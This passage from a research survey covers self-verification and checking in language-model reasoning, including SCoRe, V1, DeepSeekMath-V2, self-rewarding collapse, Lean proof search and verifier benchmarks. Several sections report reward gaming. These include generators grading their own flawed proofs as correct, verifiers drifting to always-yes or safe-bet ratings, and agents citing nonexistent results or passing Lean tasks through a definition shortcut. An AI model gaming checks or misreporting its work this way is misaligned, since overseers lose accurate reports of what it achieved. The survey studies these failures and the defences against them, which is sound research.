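SCoRe raised the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected from 9.7% to 14.5%, and cut the share of correct first answers that it made wrong from 30.0% to 2.3%, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. Part of the 23-point improvement in second-attempt accuracy comes from better first attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one attempt per problem, reached 61.8%, which is 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt.

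Revision also combined well with voting. A majority vote over 32 solutions per problem improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions, each revised once, improved it by 10.5. On HumanEval, SCoRe's second attempt scored 12.2 points higher than its first. The method may not suit small models, though. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the first-stage penalty made training collapse and the reward fell to zero. The paper suggests that small models start out too poor at correcting themselves, because a model given some fine-tuning first did not collapse.

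### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

A model can also choose among its own answers without rewriting them. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models choose badly when they score each answer in isolation. On one programming problem, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave 12 of its 16 programs the top score of 10. The system then submitted one that passed the examples but was too slow for large inputs.

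A model that scores one program at a time has no fixed scale, so it can give a plausible program a 10 until it sees a better one. When it rates two programs side by side, it can notice that one uses a faster method.

Comparing every pair among 16 candidates would take 120 calls to the model. *V1* uses a tournament with 16, 32 or 48. In each comparison the model rates both candidates from 1 to 10, and the margin determines how much the result counts:

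weight = max(|r_A − r_B| / 9, τ)

Here r_A and r_B are the two ratings, and τ is a small minimum that gives near-ties some influence. A candidate's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose a candidate beats one rival 9 to 3 and loses to another 7 to 6. The weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so its score is 0.67 / 0.78 = 0.86. Its unweighted share of wins would be 0.5.

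The tournament has two phases:

1. Every candidate takes part in a minimum number of comparisons, so that one unlucky result doesn't eliminate it.
2. The system ranks the candidates and compares close neighbours that have not met yet, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. These comparisons are the most likely to change the ranking.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 73.3% of a set of contest programming problems when it chose among 16 candidate solutions by tournament, and 66.1% when it scored each candidate in isolation. On another set of 131 problems, the tournament method solved 76.3%, while comparing the same number of randomly chosen pairs solved 72.5%, a difference of five problems. Singh and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each bug in SWE-bench Lite. Submitting the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, choosing by isolated scores fixed 28.3%,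 and choosing by tournament fixed 33.3%, although the model saw only the bug report and the patches when choosing.

The tournament still performed better when the methods made the same number of calls. But each comparison call processes two solutions, so it takes more computation. A tournament also produces a winner even when every candidate is wrong, so its rankings cannot show when a system should withhold its answer.

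### Training both skills together

In the second half of *V1*, the model trains on solving and comparing at the same time. For each problem it writes four programs, and unit tests determine which are correct. The model then rates pairs of these programs. If v is its rating of a program, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the rating earns

1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and otherwise 0

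and the reward is the average over the pair. For example, rating a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3 earns 0.45, because the second rating is too far from 0.

The cutoff prevents what the team calls the safe-bet collapse, in which a model rates every program 0.5 and always earns 0.5 without judging anything.

The other danger is that training can push the model towards writing empty programs, which are easy to reject. The same model writes and checks the programs, so it can earn the full checking reward by comparing two empty ones and rejecting both. The team therefore trains the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program, so that a model that writes only empty programs earns no reward for checking.

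The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way for 150 steps, using four samples per problem for solving and four for checking. They compared it with a model that used all eight for solving. The jointly trained model's single answers were 2.9 and 2.7 points more accurate on two sets of programming problems and 8.7 points more accurate on a third. An earlier method, RL^V by Sareen and colleagues, had also improved single answers by training one model to solve problems and to judge solutions one at a time. For comparison, the researchers trained a model to judge solutions one at a time too. With test-time checking, it solved 47.4% of one programming set, while the model trained on pairs solved 53.9%.

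Joint training also worked better when the model compared its latest programs instead of a stored set from the original model. As the generator improves, its mistakes change, and a verifier trained on the old ones is worse at detecting the new ones.

### Learning only to check

*V1* trains both skills at once, so it doesn't show how either one affects the other. Chen and colleagues separated them in *Learning to Self-Verify* (February 2026). For each of three sizes of Qwen2.5, they trained one copy only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps, with rewards based on an answer key.

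For the judging task, the team discarded problems on which every attempt failed and used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The table gives average accuracy and answer length on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows how accurately each model judged another model's solutions, with its accuracy before training in brackets.

| Parameters | Trained only to | Accuracy in solving | Tokens per answer | Accuracy in judging |
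|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% (45.6%) |
| 1.5 billion | Check | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% (45.6%) |
| 3 billion | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% (59.8%) |
| 3 billion | Check | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% (59.8%) |
| 7 billion | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% (64.5%) |
| 7 billion | Check | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% (64.5%) |

Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and their answers were shorter, about a quarter as long for models with 7 billion parameters. Training to solve improved checking little or not at all in the two smaller models. But in the largest model it improved checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to check, so the asymmetry between the two kinds of training may not hold for bigger models.

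Learning to check also worked less well than learning to solve on hard problems, which the averages don't show. On the 2025 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after learning to check and 18.1% after learning to solve.

Chen and colleagues think learning to check helps a model notice real mistakes as it works and avoid pointless rechecking. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions and asked each model to continue them. Models trained to check recovered much more often. Learning to check probably also helps because a model often has to solve a problem to judge an answer to it, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards solving.

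Alternating between periods of solving and periods of checking gave the best results. The three models averaged 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which was 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than when trained only to solve. Mixing the two tasks within each step was less effective and made the largest model worse. The extra task adds computation, and the researchers set the schedule by hand. They did not test models above 7 billion parameters or subjects other than mathematics.

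### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading proofs without an answer key

An answer key is not enough to grade a proof, because the whole argument has to be sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and grades them itself.

The team began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. The verifier lists any problems it finds and then gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, its reward is

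1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it lists don't exist. The team therefore trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, using the experts' ratings of the first verifier's analyses. Multiplying the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

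The generator then trained on the verifier's scores. Left to itself, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore required it to follow each proof with an analysis and a score of its own. Its reward, provided that it uses the right format, is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its analysis)

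The verifier supplies the proof score. The accuracy of the generator's own score is 1 minus the distance between the two scores. The meta-verification step rates the quality of the analysis. The table shows the highest possible reward in six cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
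| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A wrong proof receives a reward of up to 0.24 if the generator grades it as wrong, and nothing if the generator grades it as correct. Suppose the generator estimates that its proof has a probability c of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Ignoring differences in the quality of the analysis, grading the proof 1 adds 0.24c to the expected reward, and grading it 0 adds 0.24(1 − c). The generator should therefore grade the proof 0 whenever it estimates that the proof is more likely wrong than right. Repairing the proof is much better, since it can raise the reward from 0.24 to 1.

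These rewards depend on the verifier's opinion, so a wrong proof that fools the verifier can also earn 1. As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new training examples. Experts would take a long time to grade them, so the team automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, several meta-verifications vote on whether the flaw is real.
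3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported flaw survives the vote, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

As with OpenAI's code critic, this relies on confirming a reported flaw being easier than finding one. Repeated analyses give the verifier more chances to find a flaw. Automatic labels entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

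### Searching with 64 proofs

For the hardest problems, the finished model both generated and verified proofs in a large search. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In each later round, the system took the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. The model wrote one improved proof for each pair, so a round produced 512 new proofs. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

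Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. Both results were gold-medal level. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. The highest human score that year was 90.

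The search used far more attempts than any contestant could make, so the comparison with human scores is a poor measure of efficiency. But expert graders confirmed the proofs, which makes these results stronger evidence than the team's other tests. In one of those tests, single proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 beat those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, but the team's own verifier was the judge. Unlike its competitors, DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy verifiers of this kind.

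When the model could not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. This is useful even without a full solution, because a user can treat a proof with known gaps differently from one presented as complete.

### Blind spots and lenient grading

Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a proof is correct only if the checks can make errors independently of one another. If each check independently has a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, a flawed proof passes all 64 about 4% of the time, but it passes every time if the model cannot detect the flaw at all.

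*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shared model is especially prone to such blind spots. It may be most likely to overrate the responses it produces most readily. Testing on a fixed set of examples can miss this, because during training the verifier has to judge whatever the current model writes.

Shared parameters cause a further problem when a model's own verdicts are its reward. If π(y) is the probability of response y and V(y) is the model's verdict on it, the average reward is the sum of π(y)V(y) over all responses. A small update changes this by roughly

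Σ V(y) · Δπ(y) + Σ π(y) · ΔV(y)

The first sum grows when the model writes more of the responses it rates highly, and the second grows when it becomes more lenient towards the responses it already writes. Nothing in the training objective favors the first. *V1* and *Learning to Self-Verify* avoid this problem because tests or an answer key determine whether a verdict is right, so being lenient doesn't earn the model more reward. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator's reward comes from a verifier trained on expert grades.

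Dash and colleagues studied instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit and a banned keyword. As with rubric rewards, the model's reward was the share of checklist items that the verifier marked as met. To measure how well the model actually followed instructions, they used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions whose requirements a program can check.

When a 7-billion-parameter model, Command R7B, trained on its own verdicts without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, consistent with its learning to answer "yes" to almost every item. The team calls this the always-yes collapse. *Soft-SVeRL* counters it in several ways:

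- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a verifier on items whose correct verdicts are known.
- **Recent responses.** It trains on its own latest responses too, using only items on which most of its repeated verdicts agree.
- **A penalty for leniency.** When a response fails the checklist as a whole, the update makes "yes" verdicts on its items less likely.

With these safeguards and eight verdicts per item, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of about 17 instructions. Too strong a penalty reduced the gain, probably because it also suppressed deserved "yes" verdicts.

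A separate, stronger verifier was much more useful. Training on verdicts from GPT-OSS-20B raised the score to 84.2%, and training on verdicts from an exact program raised it to 88.9%, though these runs lasted 500 steps. With a fixed copy of the original model as the verifier, the score stayed at 73.8% after 200 steps. Keeping the verifier fixed thus prevented the collapse, but its verdicts were too poor to improve the model.

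### When all the answers agree and are wrong

Some methods train without outside labels by treating the model's most common answer as correct. The rewards can be useful even when that answer is wrong. Suppose 10 of 32 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 are right and 18 give various other wrong answers. The method wrongly rewards the 10 and wrongly fails the 4, but it correctly fails the other 18, so 56% of its verdicts are right.

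Training then makes the model's answers more alike. If 28 of the 32 attempts later give the same wrong answer, three give other wrong answers, and one gives the right answer, only the verdicts on those three are right, or 9% of the total. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they ran an earlier method based on majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%.

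*CoVerRL* has the model that generates solutions also check up to eight of those that reach the majority answer. If half or more of them fail the check, the system drops the question. The majority vote also determines the verifier's training labels. Solutions that reach the most common answer are labelled correct, and a solution with the rarest answer is labelled incorrect. The verifier can still learn to contradict the majority, because the majority is right on most questions and the labels therefore reward recognizing sound reasoning.

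In one training run, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier caught rose from 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded about 5% of correct ones. If 75% of majority answers are right, a filter with those final rates keeps a set of labels of which 85% are right. Across three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, *CoVerRL* beat the earlier method by 4.7 to 5.9 points after the model had revised the answers it rejected.

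Pan and colleagues also saw the opposite of the always-yes collapse, in which the verifier learned to reject everything and accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened when they combined majority labels with an existing method for training verification and revision, without balancing the examples. Correct solutions tend to resemble one another while wrong ones vary widely, so the model learned mostly from the wrong ones. *CoVerRL* therefore trains on equal numbers of solutions labelled correct and incorrect.

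Self-checking seems to help most when a model's answers to the same question disagree. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared labels chosen by a model's own verifier with labels chosen by majority vote. When few attempts agreed, the verifier's labels were up to about 5 points more accurate. The advantage was close to zero at medium agreement and disappeared at high agreement. Li and colleagues therefore use the verifier's labels only for low-agreement questions, and train the verifier on high-agreement questions.

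That leaves mistakes shared by most answers uncorrected. The verifier may still be able to detect them, even though it shows no advantage at high agreement, because most majority answers there are already right and there is little accuracy left to gain. But a system that treats every strong majority answer as correct will also train its verifier to accept the wrong ones.

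## What changes when the checker is exact?

The proof assistant Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid, whereas a trained verifier only estimates whether the proof is correct. A short theorem and its proof look like this in Lean:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a ≤ b) (h2 : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c :=
  Nat.le_trans h1 h2
```

The first line states that for natural numbers a, b and c, if a ≤ b (h1) and b ≤ c (h2), then a ≤ c. The second line proves the theorem by applying a library result to h1 and h2. Lean would reject the proof if h1 and h2 were swapped, because an inequality that ends at c does not connect to one that starts at a.

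Longer proofs usually consist of tactics, which are commands that simplify or prove the current goal. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns the tactics into a single program, called the proof term, which the kernel checks. The kernel therefore rejects an invalid proof even if a faulty tactic produced it.

A file can still compile without proving its theorem. The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without a proof, and a file can declare the theorem as a new axiom. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that compares the finished file with a separate copy of the statement and accepts the file only if the statements match and the proof is complete.

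### No precision ceiling for the formal statement

With these safeguards, Lean accepts no invalid proofs, so the precision ceiling disappears and the chance of success equals coverage. The table compares Lean with a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, when each attempt has a p = 1% chance of being a valid formal proof.

| Attempts | Imperfect verifier | Exact checker |
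|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 8.3% | 99.3% |

An exact checker makes it worthwhile to search for rare successes, but it does not make them more common. Writing a complete Lean proof may also be much harder for a model than writing a sound argument in ordinary language, so requiring formal proofs can make successes rarer.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, used Lean's verdicts as training rewards. Because people had written relatively few formal proofs, the team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean for training, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The translations did not all have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the system can try to prove or disprove,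 and Lean can check the result.

AlphaProof then learned by searching for proofs:

1. A language model looks at the current goal and the facts already proved, and proposes tactics.
2. A search explores sequences of tactics, using the AlphaZero method that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go.
3. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.
4. The system trains the model on the proofs it finds, which helps it solve harder problems.

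DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in ordinary reasoning. In Lean, a step is one tactic, and Lean lists the goals that remain after each tactic, so the search always has a well-defined position, much as in chess.

On a very hard problem, every attempt may fail, which leaves the system nothing to learn from. AlphaProof therefore generates variants of the problem and trains on those as well as the original. For a claim about all integers, one variant might cover only even integers. By proving easier variants, the model can learn techniques it needs for the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this test-time reinforcement learning.

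People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, though, while contestants had two 4.5-hour sessions. DeepSeekMath-V2, which checks its own proofs in ordinary language, later reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, so contest mathematics does not require an exact checker.

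### A plain loop on open problems

An exact checker is more useful on open problems, where there is no answer key and experts are scarce. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, gave agents open problems as Lean files with `sorry` in place of the proof. Their basic agent runs a simple loop:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes part of a proof, leaving `sorry` where it has not yet found an argument.
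2. Lean compiles the file, and the model uses any error messages to revise it.
3. If a session ends without a full proof, the model adds notes on what it has learned, and the next session continues from there.

The full agent can also send unfinished parts to AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared pool of partial proofs. Lean cannot rank these, because a nearly complete proof and a hopeless one both contain `sorry`. A cheaper model therefore compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search favours those it rates highly. The model's mistakes can waste computation but cannot make a wrong proof pass, because Lean still checks the result.

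One of the problems, open since 1996, is about adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only those digits in base 4. The question is whether the possible sums have positive lower density, which roughly means that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to n, once n is large. In one attempt, AlphaProof proved three of four subgoals. Gemini broke the fourth into smaller lemmas and AlphaProof proved those too, which showed that the sums do not have positive lower density.

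The full agent solved 9 of 353 problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

When Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the basic agent on the nine Erdős problems, it solved all of them. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. If anything, this comparison favours the full agent, because the basic agent was not tried on problems that the full agent had missed. Smaller Gemini models in the same loop solved none of the nine, and neither did AlphaProof alone. Lean applied the same standard in every run, so the difference came from the generator.

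The failed attempts show what a less strict checker might let through. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. It also cited "established" results that did not exist. Lean still marked these proofs as unfinished because the lemmas contained `sorry`.

Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the basic agent's success to better language models and compiler feedback. They add that the full agent's advantage on the hardest problems may shrink as models improve.

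The cost per solved problem looks low partly because it excludes money spent on failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test with a fixed budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at about $10,000 per solution with the failures included. Four other models solved none.

### Proofs too long to read

In November 2026, L. Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely linked to the prime numbers. The proof, found with Claude, came as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

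A step verifier that was right about 99.999% of lines would make about 170 mistakes in a proof of about 17 million lines. Lean's kernel does not become less reliable as a proof gets longer. To know what Lean has checked, a reader needs to read only the theorem statement and the definitions it uses.

Mathematicians can know that a proof has been verified without understanding it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is still basically an appeal to authority. He wants mathematicians to keep testing arguments until they are personally convinced.

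### When the checker is another language model

Lean can check only mathematics that someone has expressed in Lean. Its main library, Mathlib, contains more than 267,000 theorems, but much current research uses concepts it lacks. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes were concentrated in fields Mathlib covers well.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia avoids this limit by working in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that writes a proof, a verifier that looks for errors and a reviser that tries to fix them. All three rely on a language model. In a study of 700 Erdős problems, Aletheia autonomously solved four open ones. It also attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions were still unpublished, and a majority of expert assessors accepted six of its answers. People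 had to judge these proofs because the verifier's approval was not enough. *LeanMarathon* (2026) later formalised the main argument for one of the Erdős problems in Lean.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested language-model verifiers on 21 First Proof solutions that experts had already judged. Sun's agent tries to write out each step in full, listing what the step takes from the proof itself, what it takes from other work and what is routine. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source. Before rejecting a step as wrong, the agent must name a specific error and check whether its objection is only a quibble. If it gets stuck on a step, it rejects the proof. The table gives averages over three runs.

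| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

All three simpler verifiers accepted one of Aletheia's flawed proofs in every run. Sun's agent caught it, but also rejected three valid proofs because it didn't apply the conventions of their fields. It rejected two of them on the grounds that certain matrices could have zeros on the diagonal, which would make a later division impossible. Specialists take for granted that the matrices in that problem have no zeros there.

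Sun's agent and the sentence-by-sentence check both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so the strict method mainly changed which errors occurred. Ten flawed proofs are too few to show that a verifier never accepts one, since a verifier that accepted a quarter of all flawed proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws, but Sun suspects that it had seen online discussions of the proofs.

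Liu and collaborators ran a larger test with their system OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real. On 94 First Proof solutions, with wrongful rejections limited to 5% of valid proofs, the best version caught 62.3% of the flawed ones, while a vote over 16 ordinary judgements caught 35.9%. The team deliberately used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, but the result still shows how quickly false acceptances add up in a search. If 10% of candidate proofs are valid, and a verifier accepts 95% of those and 37.7% of the rest, only 22% of the proofs it accepts are valid.

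With stronger models, OSVerify found errors that other checks had missed. Twelve rounds of review by Claude and GPT models found nothing wrong with a draft proof in number theory, but OSVerify then found a mistake. It also found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed these mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision.

A system can use both an exact checker and a fallible one. In work by Ju and colleagues, an agent called Rethlas writes a proof in ordinary language and revises it until a language-model verifier accepts it. A second agent, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean and fills in gaps. Together the agents settled a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 2014. Mistakes by the language-model verifier are tolerable here because it only decides which proofs to formalise, and Lean checks the formal proof.

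### Does the formal statement mean the intended question?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what someone meant to ask. For example, Lean accepts a proof that a − b ≥ 0 for all natural numbers a and b, because it defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 2 − 3 is 0. This valid proof would mislead anyone who had ordinary subtraction in mind.

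Tsoukalas and colleagues ran into this problem several times. In two Erdős problems, the word "density" was ambiguous, and the agent's first proofs used an interpretation that the team later corrected. The agent then solved the corrected versions. In another case, it solved a problem for real-valued functions, but the mathematician who had posed it confirmed that he meant complex-valued ones.

A model had written the formal statements of the OEIS conjectures, so the agent had to prove that each formal definition produced the right first few terms of its sequence, and people reviewed the successful proofs afterwards. The review matters because searching many conjectures tends to pick out badly stated ones. Suppose 50 of 500 formal statements are wrong and half of those are easy to prove, while the agent can prove 4% of the faithful ones. It would then produce 25 valid proofs of wrong statements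 and 18 of faithful ones, so the wrong statements would again put a ceiling on precision even though Lean checked every proof correctly.

An agent that can change definitions may also learn to exploit them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. In reinforcement learning, a shortcut like this would earn the full reward.

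Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, measured how often a model's formal statements were faithful. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who trained models only to check.) Their system uses separate agents for statements and proofs, and fixes the main statement before any work on its proof begins. On 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, it produced these results with two underlying models:

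| Model | Statement compiles | Statement compiles and is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3% | 61.5% |

Nearly all the statements compiled, but about two in five of those that did had the wrong meaning. The next-best system, Claude Code, produced faithful statements 41% and 29% of the time with the same models. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged faithfulness, so these rates depend on an imperfect verifier.

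An automatic method can instead try to prove that a new formal statement is equivalent to a reference version, but someone first has to decide that the reference version expresses the intended question. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that a person has to make this judgment at some point. A program can compare two formal statements, but any formal version of the original question could also fail to express what was intended.

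### A small amount of difficult reading

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much reading this judgement requires for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements only 55.6 KB, or about 0.26% as much. But the statements introduced 218 definitions, including some for standard concepts. A specialist who also reads Lean has to compare each of these with its usual meaning. OpenAI's records listed the formalisation as reviewed by an agent. Using library definitions wherever possible would have made the statements easier to check.

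A faithful statement still doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted its proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

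They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code uses five. Lean therefore did not check that estimate as the paper states it. This does not show that the paper is wrong or weaken the Lean proof.

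This distinction helps clarify a dispute about one of the ten August results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture says that certain infinite groups are determined by algebras built from them. Within a day, a critic objected that the groups in the counterexample don't meet a condition the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the criticism, and other readers found an apparent error in the critic's argument.

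According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the disputed condition with its standard definition, so Lean's acceptance means that the groups in the formal proof satisfy it. The critic could still be right about the written paper if its construction differs from the one in Lean. The formal statement could also misrepresent the conjecture through one of its other definitions. One of them covers only some of the spaces on which a group can act, and a specialist would have to decide whether that matters. The statement is 223 lines long, but four weeks after its release, Kallel and El Louadi could find no public record that a qualified specialist had read it and explained what it means.

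## How are the methods compared, and what do the comparisons show?

Tests of a verifier can measure how well the verifier judges fixed solutions, how well it chooses among a generator's samples, or how often the whole system succeeds with a given amount of compute. A verifier can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Judging fixed solutions

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked verifiers to find the earliest error in each of 3,400 mathematics solutions, or to report that there was none. (This is a different team from the Zheng and colleagues who surveyed step verifiers.) Twelve open models wrote the solutions to problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level. Experts marked the first wrong step, if any, and the team kept a solution only if three of up to five experts agreed.

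One problem asks for an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but its third step claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and leads to 28° instead of 152°. A verifier gets credit only if it identifies the third step as the error.

The score combines a, the accuracy on flawed solutions, with b, the accuracy on correct ones:

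F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

On the GSM8K problems, GPT-4o located 70.0% of the errors and recognised 91.2% of the correct solutions in 2024. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, was 79.2. A verifier that called every solution correct would recognise all the correct solutions but locate no errors, so its F1 would be 0. The overall score is the average F1 over four sets of problems.

Several other benchmarks also test judgement on fixed material:

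- *PRMBench* (2025) tests step verifiers for simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, which includes noticing redundant steps. Its problems come from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves verifiers trained on that dataset out of the comparison.
- *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests general-purpose scorers on factual accuracy, mathematics and other skills. In most categories, the scorer has to rate one good response above three worse ones.
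- JudgeBench gives a judge two answers to a hard question, one right and one wrong, and asks which is better.
- IMO-GradingBench contains about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 olympiad-level problems. Hard2Verify also tests verifiers on difficult proofs.

*LeanPRM* reported the following scores in October 2026. The PRMBench column gives accuracy in finding the first error. The last two columns give balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed ones, so guessing scores 50. The last two rows are small verifiers trained on different labels.

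| Verifier | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 47.4 | 72.8 | 66.4 |

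ProcessBench no longer separates these models well. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024, higher than any of the 2026 models in the table, but it probably wasn't better at finding errors. The two evaluations used different instructions, and experts often disagree about where an error starts. Even among the flawed solutions that the team kept from the hardest problem set, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8%. The proof benchmarks show a much clearer gap between the small verifiers and the large models.

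*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a stricter grading rule that accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. With this rule, a trained verifier scored 82.1 on the benchmark's own version of F1, ahead of GPT-5.5. The rule helps catch flaws that a single check usually misses. If each check independently has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, a flawed proof passes all eight only 6% of the time. But if each check also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, only 66% of valid proofs pass.

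### Why a good judge can be a poor selector

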